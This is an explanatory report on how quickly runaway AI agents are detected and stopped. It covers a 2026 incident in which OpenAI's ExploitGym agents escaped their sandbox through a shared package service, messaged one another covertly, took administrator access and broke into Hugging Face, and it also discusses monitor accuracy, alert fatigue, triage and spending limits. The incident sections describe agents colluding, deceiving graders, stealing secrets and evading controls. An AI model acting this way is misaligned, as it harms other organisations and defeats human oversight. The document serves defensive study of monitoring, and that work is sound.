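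Most of the runaways in the published accounts were accidents, so unreliable reasoning matters less for them. An agent stuck on a failed query has no reason to hide it, so its reasoning may show the confusion. But its reasoning may also describe steady progress when there is none, so a reviewer looking for loops still needs an independent measure of progress.

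## Why did OpenAI's agents run on after the first alarms in 2026?

The agents ran on because the people who investigated the first alarm saw no need to stop them. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI traced an alert to a security test and let the test continue. Eight days later, after the agents had crashed an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests. The agents soon got back onto the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's next alert came 11.5 days after the agents regained internet access.

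Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately in a sealed environment, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, believes the agents broke into its systems to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

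Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of more than 500 an hour. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

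The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their data didn't cover a small part of the activity, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so they can't confirm when alarms went off or how staff responded.

### The timeline

Most times in this table come from OpenAI's technical report, but the time of the last action against Hugging Face comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction. All times are in UTC.

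| Time | Event | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first unsanctioned message | – |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first reach the internet through the package service; around this time, an internal team notices | 14 days |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the service | 31 days |
| 27 June, time not given | First alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 4–28 hours |
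| 4 July, late | The service fails under the agents' activity | About a week |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident | Up to a day |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt service goes online | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first disclose internal data to an agent | 76 hours 32 minutes |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face | 57 hours 36 minutes |
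| 19 July, 12:03 | Next alert at OpenAI | 5 days 22 hours |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the runs | 2 hours 54 minutes |

How long the agents went undetected depends on which event you count from. OpenAI opened its security incident 54 days after the first message, 40 days after the agents first reached the internet and nine days after they gained administrator access. An agent had also written a file to the package service on 20 April, 76 days before the incident, but writing one file barely counts as running away.

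OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records don't always agree. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an outside machine to use as a base. OpenAI dates the first confirmed full control of that machine to 11:34 on 9 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 04:01, seven and a half hours earlier, based on Hugging Face's evidence.

### The alert that staff explained correctly

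On 27 June a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. If the date is in UTC, the alert came between 4 and 28 hours after the agents gained administrator access. The staff who investigated correctly linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They then advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

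The alarm delay was therefore at most about a day, but detection latency kept growing for another eight days. OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue, unlike the engineer in the Friday example, who misread the alert.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One likely explanation is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to act like attackers, so an alert about scanning could look like a sign the test was working. But each agent has a particular target, and the package service wasn't one of them. Checking what the agents were attacking would have shown which activity was assigned.

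The staff may also have made the mistake of judging the alert on its own. The agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves at 20:28 and 20:37 the previous evening. OpenAI mentions finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July, when responders investigated the service after it failed. A network scan alone could pass for clumsy test behaviour, but it would have been much harder to excuse alongside a new administrator account that no employee had created.

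Stopping the run on 27 June would have limited what the agents could do next. At 04:55 on 29 June, they began running their own programs inside the package service, which gave them a lasting foothold. They kept using the service so heavily that it failed. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that this outage finally led to a real investigation. If the agents had used the service less, it might have stayed up and they might have gone on for longer.

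An earlier stop might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the activity on 5 July, but after the tests restarted, the agents broke into Hugging Face through a different weakness. If staff had made the same repairs on 27 June and then restarted the tests, the agents might have broken in a week earlier.

### What another team had already seen

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message system and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. By early July, the staff who handled the June alert had seen the messages too. But according to OpenAI, the leaders then responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the message system existed or that the communication mattered.

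To repair the service, OpenAI removed the agents' shared password, blocked the weak points they had used and restricted the requests they could make. It also deleted their messages, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. These steps closed the known routes, but the agents could still look for another way to communicate.

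OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. Within about 24 hours, by 00:06 on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet, and by 16:01 they had a new message system. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating since May, they might have treated the agents' communication as a problem in itself and paused the tests for longer.

The late-May sighting was also a chance to act before OpenAI trained the model that did most of the damage. Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting. During training, the model had access to the package service and could benefit from messages that earlier agents had left. In later reviews of one of its training runs, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as the run progressed.

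Delay during training can therefore do harm that continues after the run is stopped, whereas the loss from an agent looping in normal use usually ends when somebody stops it. In training, a forbidden shortcut that succeeds can earn a reward, which makes the model more likely to try similar shortcuts later. OpenAI found cases where this had happened. Stopping the run in June wouldn't have removed habits the model had already learned.

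### Eleven and a half days without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert about the agents between 00:06 on 8 July and 12:03 on 19 July. One cause was a gap in coverage, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on coding work. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, and the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI mentions no alert from the blocked attempt. Alerts on such attempts could give an early signal with almost no extra effort, because an agent in a sealed test has little reason to try connecting to the internet.

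Monitoring how many tokens the agents used probably wouldn't have helped, because the test allowed very high use. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it gave some of them far more tokens to reason with than its customers can use.

Lack of progress would have been a better clue. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join the message system the longer they worked. A rule that ended or reviewed long runs without progress would have applied to many of the agents involved, though it would also have cut short some honest attempts at hard problems.

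The alert on 19 July was partly luck. It concerned agents' actions inside OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's tools never detected that attack, so the 11.5 days don't measure how quickly the tools could detect it. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the interval could have been much longer.

Some of the agents active on 19 July used another unreleased model, and they regained administrator access with a stolen key and a program that earlier agents had left behind. Horatau blames OpenAI's cleanup after the first compromise, but the only theft of such a key in OpenAI's timeline was on 13 July, a week after the cleanup. If that was the same key, the agents could still use it six days later because nobody knew that it had been stolen.

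OpenAI also took a while to connect the alert with the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison recounts, Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own agents.

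Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation, and OpenAI had the agents' logs. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until about nine days after they first obtained Hugging Face's data, and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

After the alert at 12:03, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping ExploitGym runs. OpenAI doesn't say when they recognised the problem, so we can't divide this time between detection latency and time to stop.

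At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys), including some belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, an agent solved a test challenge in the intended way. A system that tracked only completed tasks would have recorded a success.

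A response twice as fast would have started at 14:50, seven minutes too late to protect the secrets. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the theft.

Stopping the runs was only part of the response. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They deleted the previous afternoon's account at 00:55, almost 13 hours after the alert. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. There is no evidence that this version was misbehaving, but an operator can't be confident that a runaway has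 ended without a list of everywhere the model is running.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems within 57 hours and 36 minutes of the first disclosure of data. According to noze, the last recorded action came after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, detection took roughly 43 to 58 hours.

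The first disclosure came early on a Saturday. About two thirds of the actions Hugging Face recovered took place that weekend, including 7,677 on Saturday, or one every 11 seconds. By 22:43 on Saturday, the agents had administrator access to several groups of internal machines, according to noze. They began copying the company's source code at 00:50 on Monday.

A responder who intervened on Saturday afternoon could have prevented both. One who intervened on Sunday morning could have prevented only the copying, and one who started work on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent either.

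Several layers of Hugging Face's security software picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts' severity stayed too low and the signals weren't combined while the attack was under way. This explanation comes from noze's summary of *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Hugging Face said in its earlier disclosure that correlating signals exposed the break-in. The two accounts can both be true if the correlation happened late.

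Weak signals are much stronger evidence in combination. Suppose there is normally a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder is active, and a signal is three times as likely when one is present. A single signal raises the chance only to about 3 in 10,000, which is too low to justify paging someone. Ten independent signals like it raise the chance to about 86%. CUSUM relies on the same idea.

The agents' many failed attempts made weak signals harder to combine. In extracts that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful route hidden among the failures. SANS, which trains security staff, also notes that the early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. It recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because an agent that uses one immediately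 produces a strong signal.

Correlating signals doesn't save time if the result arrives as a low-priority alert. On a Saturday, an alert not marked urgent can wait two days. Hugging Face lists better alerting among its fixes, so that a high-severity signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that both the alert's severity level and the weekend contributed to the delay, but the company doesn't say how much each one added.

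Weekend timing is a poorer explanation for what happened at OpenAI. Staff investigated the alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, even though all three fell on a weekend. They may have had fewer colleagues to consult, but someone was there to make a decision.

Hugging Face also lost some time after it detected the attack. It first tried to analyse the agents' logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It says such an analysis would usually take days. The agents had disguised much of their data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze.

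### Would OpenAI's present monitor have paged staff sooner?

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first disclosure of data, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, more than nine days before the real alert but possibly as much as 52 hours after the agents regained internet access.

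The claim is plausible. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's grader, and that their attempts to tamper with records hadn't affected the logs its monitors read.

The number of agents would also have made detection easier, because one flagged agent can expose the whole group. More than 50 agents had joined the main message system within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. A monitor with a 10% chance of catching each agent, independently of the others, would have had a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of the 50. But the agents behaved similarly, so a monitor that missed one might well have missed many.

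However, OpenAI is testing the monitor on an incident it has already studied. It acknowledges that its reviews of past runs became better at finding this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". It doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the current monitor, but it expanded the monitor after the incident, so hindsight probably helped there too. Dubey's simple checks did almost as well on new runs, but those runs involved the same kind of task. The next group of agents to leave a test may do something OpenAI hasn't seen before.

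OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly paged someone for one in 1,000 harmless runs, 20,000 such runs would produce 20 false pages. Models often cheat in less serious ways, such as looking up answers on public websites. A monitor that paged someone for every such case would have caught the July agents early, but staff might have stopped taking its pages seriously by then.

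Two of OpenAI's other claims have similar weaknesses. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the reviewer that checks Codex's requests to leave its sandbox would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but it doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. OpenAI also says the filters on its public products would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym tests whether models can attack software, so these filters would presumably also have flagged agents that were doing the test properly, and OpenAI had switched them off for that reason.

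Even paging staff early might not have stopped the agents. On 27 June, staff received an alert, identified the cause and let the run continue. The claim about the new monitor covers only when the page would have gone out, so it also matters whether whoever receives the next page is expected to stop the run.

OpenAI could also have tested the monitor on earlier events. The agents were leaving messages by 12 May and reaching the internet by 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say when the monitor would have paged anyone about either. A page in May would have been far more useful than one on 10 July, because OpenAI had not yet begun training the model that led the attack.

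No outside group has confirmed the claim. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of the investigation. For a fairer test, OpenAI could stop changing the monitor, have people who didn't build it plant new kinds of forbidden behaviour among ordinary runs, and publish how long the monitor took to page someone each time and how many pages were false alarms.

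## How does alert fatigue lengthen detection?

When most alerts need no action, people respond to all of them more slowly and ignore or mute some. Runaway agents are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor flags far more healthy runs than runaways. The best measurements of alert fatigue come from hospitals and security teams, not from people who supervise agents. People also blame fatigue for some missed alarms that had other causes, such as messages that nobody was assigned to read.

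### Why most alerts are false

The selective reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested flagged 72.8% of harmful runs and 5.9% of safe ones. If an operator's agents start 10,000 runs a day and 10 of them run away, a monitor with the same accuracy would flag about 7 of the runaways and 589 of the 9,990 healthy runs, so only 1.2% of its alerts would be real. In the test, 59 of the 63 flagged runs (94%) were harmful, because more than half of all the runs were harmful.

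The table keeps recall at 72.8% and changes only the share of healthy runs that the monitor wrongly flags.

| Healthy runs flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (the rate in Zhang and colleagues' validation runs) | 2,418 | 0.3% |
| 5.9% | 589 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 7% |
| 0.073% | 7 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 88% |

The monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 1,370 healthy runs if half its alerts were to be real. Catching all ten runaways would raise precision only from 1.2% to 1.7%. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false alarm rate was that low, a tester would need about 4,100 healthy runs without a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues had 68.

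Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about network intruders. In the paper's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. A monitor that checks an agent's every step needs a similarly low false alarm rate. If each run has 100 steps and the errors are independent, one false alarm in 1,370 runs means one in 137,000 steps.

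In 1999, Axelsson predicted that a high share of false alarms would "teach" security officers to ignore all alarms, even when they had time to check every one.

### Learned distrust

Psychologists have since found good support for it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises experiments in which people were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They acted on about that percentage of its alarms. If people treated the operator's monitor this way, they would act on one alert in 82 and miss all seven real ones on about nine days out of ten. That rate is far below the range the experiments covered, and people do better when they can check an alarm easily. When they can't, they tend to obey every alarm or ignore them all.

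In hospitals' adult intensive care units, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient each day, and over 80% need no action, according to studies cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of patient alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward needed action.

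The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They compared the nurses' response times with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Median response | A quarter of responses took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
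| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

On the general ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses became much slower, so an operator who tracked only the median would have missed the problem. Forty extra minutes of delay would cost about $180 with an agent like DN42's and about $33,000 with one that spends as fast as the accounting agent.

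These figures show an association, and the researchers couldn't adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. Some groups were also small, with only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward following 80 or more needless ones.

Slow responses can also be sensible. Bonafide's group later filmed 551 hours of care on a general ward, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses reached patients in 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes otherwise. According to HealthDay, nurses took about twice as long when family members were in the room, and the delays harmed none of the 100 patients. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' intuition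 about which alarms mattered was correct.

Nurses have information that an agent's operator often lacks. They can learn a lot from the type of alarm, and a relative at the bedside can call for help. A spending alert looks much the same whether an agent stuck in a loop or a weekend batch job caused it.

### Too many alerts and too few real ones

People can miss alerts they fully trust if they don't have time to check them. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one person can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift. With 597 alerts a day, that person has an 8% chance of reaching any particular one.

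Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, receive far more than that. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre over four years. The SOC had nine members and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation.

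Even so, the SOC detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, according to its records of 227 attacks over 20 years. A huge number of alerts doesn't by itself prove that detection is slow, because nobody reads them one at a time, and since 2020 software has handled some of them without human involvement. Fatigue also can't explain every miss, since four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years could not be detected from the network alerts.

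The best-known staffing limits for on-call engineers come from Google's *Being On-Call*. It estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the follow-up, and therefore allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift. A typical day should have none. These limits are based on Google's experience of running services, not on a study of how quickly tired engineers respond. An operator with ten runaways a day would find them hard to meet, since even a perfect monitor would report more than twice the permitted number of incidents.

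Rarity may also make real problems harder to recognise. In the 2023 controlled experiment, 51 volunteers recruited at a university each judged 50 alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Both groups escalated about 85% of the real alarms, but the group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Only 33% of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

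The base rate again explains most of that gap in precision. The first group passed on roughly a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had made errors at the same rate, about 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms change how people work. But the task took less than an hour, so the experiment couldn't show what months of false alarms would do.

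The paper contrasts its result with a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the messages were harmless. The operator's monitor is close to that level, with 98.8% of its alerts false.

### Muted alerts

The engineer who closed the Friday email might also have switched off alerts for weekend jobs. The next loop on a weekend would then raise no alert and could go unnoticed until the invoice arrived.

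Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured how long exclusions last, using nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. An exclusion stops a rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a type of attack, so nobody seems to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

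Many exclusions are also broader than they look. An ordinary program could qualify for 64.1% of those based on a file's location or name just by using the right filename. An operator who exempts every job called "weekend-batch" has the same problem, because the exemption still applies when one of those jobs gets stuck in a loop.

The study covers shared rules, so individual companies may review their own exclusions more carefully. But its evidence is stronger than most claims about alert fatigue in security, which rely on asking people how they feel. Slides by Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by the research firm Forrester in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt their team was overwhelmed. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers, and 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. Neither result shows how much alert fatigue delayed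 the detection of attacks. Medical surveys have the further problem that researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, according to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The program was ordinary trading software, but it ran out of control much as a looping AI agent does.

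The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In the days before the incident, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which no longer stopped after filling a customer's order. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending further orders to the market, causing more than four million trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the original orders were complete, but the trading program never received that information.

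Before Knight lost any money, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the trading program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at 8:01 that morning, and the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares building up when the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

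Knight therefore probably spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the problem rather than detecting it. The SEC announced that Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### When fatigue is not the cause

Critics of the idea of alert fatigue could fairly cite Knight. Nobody had told its staff that the 97 emails were an alarm, so they had not lost faith in one. A single email would probably have gone unread too. The emails were badly routed, and the later confusion was partly a failure of authority.

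One way to test whether alert fatigue caused a delay is to ask whether people would have acted if the alert had been the only one that week. OpenAI's staff probably would not have acted on 27 June even then, because they understood the alert and decided to let the run continue. Hugging Face's weekend delay also seems to have been due more to low severity levels than to alert fatigue.

In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool had found the malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The alarm had reached the right people, who may have doubted it, though this is a guess. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned this feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security operations centers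 (SOCs) avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them wary of disrupting the business. Distrust of alarms can therefore lengthen a response even when nobody is tired.

Reducing the number of alerts would mainly help teams that already send them to someone who can stop the agent. It would not have fixed Knight's problem or OpenAI's.

### Remedies and their costs

One way to reduce alert fatigue is to write better rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network attacks, found that rules created significantly more work if they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A SOC that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload while maintaining coverage. An agent's operator could likewise send one alert per run instead of one per step. But engineers may quieten a rule by adding exclusions, which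 then stay for years. An expiry date on each exclusion would force somebody to review it.

Waiting briefly before sending an alert can also prevent many unnecessary alerts. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second wait would cost about $2 with an agent like DN42's but more than $400 with one like the accounting agent, so the wait should be shorter for agents that can spend quickly.

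Grouping related alerts can greatly reduce their number. One 2021 break-in at the supercomputing centre set off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were of the same type. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives, though this result comes from a single company. Grouping can also hide a problem. If a tool outage triggers alerts for 200 agents and one of them is looping for a different reason, an engineer who closes the group also closes the looping agent's alert.

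The evidence for ranking alerts is better than it was a year ago. Since 2018, security teams have used "risk-based alerting", which scores each alert partly by what else is happening on the same machine. Companies reported results such as 80% fewer alerts, but that doesn't show whether they missed more attacks. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on eight sets of alerts, in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). Their best combination of scores ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for each rule's severity level alone.

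Suppose the operator achieved the same with the monitor's 589 false alerts. On average, about 47 of them would rank above a real alert, compared with 165 under severity levels alone and 295 in random order. Reviewing those 47 would still take one person a day.

Some of the scores would work poorly for runaway agents. Uetz and colleagues treat alerts as riskier if they are rare, irregular and of several different types. A looping agent may set off the same alert at regular intervals, so those scores would rank it low. Only the score for many alerts in a short time would raise its rank.

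Some indirect evidence supports rotating staff more often. HealthExec reports that nurses' response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. If that compounds, a response in the eighth hour takes 2.7 times as long as in the first. But each handover brings in someone who knows less about what has already happened. Training seems to help only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61.1% of alarms without dealing with the cause. After they received a manual, the share fell to 53.1%.

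### Triage by language models

A language model doesn't get tired, so many companies want one to read the alerts and pass on only those that matter. Hugging Face says this kind of triage first revealed its July intrusion.

Results depend heavily on how the model investigates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for agents that could search the logs surrounding an alert. Given 1,247 security alerts, the agents dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of those that came from attacks, depending on the design.

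The agents dismissed attacks partly because they took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. This would be a serious weakness with runaway agents, because a search for errors in a looping agent's log may well find none. Asking the model to review its own decision reduced accuracy. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

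The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, it would reduce the operator's 597 daily alerts to about 14, and half of those 14 would be real.

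However, the test was easier than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors that produced no harmless alerts. Passing on every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. An operator's alerts about runaways and healthy runs may all come from the same rule, which would make them much harder to separate.

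Triage also dismisses alerts that nobody then reads, so if it dismisses a real runaway, the mistake can go unnoticed for as long as the agent keeps running. Reading a random 5% of dismissed alerts would find a particular missed runaway only one time in 20. Planted runaways, like Anthropic's test records, would be a better check.

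## When should software stop an agent without waiting for a person?

Software should stop an agent without waiting for a person when the wait would probably do more harm than interrupting a healthy agent. If an agent like DN42's triggers an alert eight hours before anyone will look, stopping it can be worthwhile even when 19 in 20 such alerts are false. Limits on steps, time or spending don't need an alert, but each kind of limit misses some cases. An agent can keep acting for minutes after software orders it to stop.

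### Limits on steps and spending

| Limit | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or time per run | A loop within one run | Expensive steps, loops that open new runs, rented machines that outlast the run |
| Spending per run | A costly loop within one run | Loops that open new runs |
| Spending per agent | Loops spread over many runs | Fan-outs, unless helpers' costs count towards the agent that started them |
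| Spending per account | Any agent that spends through the account | It stops healthy agents too |
| Permissions that expire | An agent that nobody is supervising | Automatic renewal |
| Circuit breaker outside the agent | Any agent that meets its condition | A crash of the breaker, or a route around it |

Step limits are crude but simple to add. The Friday agent sent a query every 5.4 seconds, so a limit of 100 steps would have ended its run after nine minutes, when it had cost $6.

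Step limits are a poor substitute for a dollar limit, because some steps cost far more than others. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested a retry loop under several kinds of limit, with a cap of about half a cent. Programs that counted only steps spent up to 1,395% of the cap. Programs that added up the cost after each call overspent by less, but they allowed the call that broke the cap and refused only the next one.

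A freeCodeCamp tutorial tells developers to check the token limit before each call, but its sample code can still let an agent exceed the limit because it counts only the tokens already used. If the limit is 15,000 tokens and the agent has used 14,900, the code allows another call, which might use 10,000 more.

Several agents sharing a budget can overshoot it by much more than a single agent can. Suppose they have spent $95 of a $100 cap when ten of them check it at the same moment. Each finds $5 left and makes a $4 call, so the total reaches $135. In Khan's test of this race condition, the agents overspent in all 30 trials, but never when a lock made them access the spending counter one at a time.

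### Reserving tokens before each call

A program can avoid both problems by setting aside the most a call could cost before making it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system around this idea in *Bounded Autonomy*. They designed it to counter attackers who feed an agent text that inflates its costs, but the accounting works the same way when costs rise by accident.

Every call goes through a gateway that the agent can't bypass, in four stages:

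1. Reserve. The gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the longest answer it will allow, and sets that amount aside.
2. Dispatch. It records that the call is under way and sends it. If the outcome never becomes clear, the reservation stays locked.
3. Settle. It charges the tokens the call actually used and returns the rest.
4. Verify and release. It checks the result before passing it to the agent.

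The ledger must always balance:

total cap = spent + reserved + subtask budgets + unallocated + recovery pool.

Each subtask gets one budget, and a retry or restart does not renew it. Chen and colleagues keep 10% of the total in a recovery pool for interrupted subtasks and allow three recovery attempts per run.

In this invented example, a run has a cap of one million tokens, and the agent loops on a subtask with a budget of 200,000. Each call sends 30,000 tokens and returns 4,000, though it may return up to 16,000. The figures are in thousands of tokens.

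| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask budget | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Subtask gets its budget | 0 | 0 | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| Gateway reserves call 1 | 0 | 46 | 154 | 700 | 100 |
| Gateway settles call 1 | 34 | 0 | 166 | 700 | 100 |
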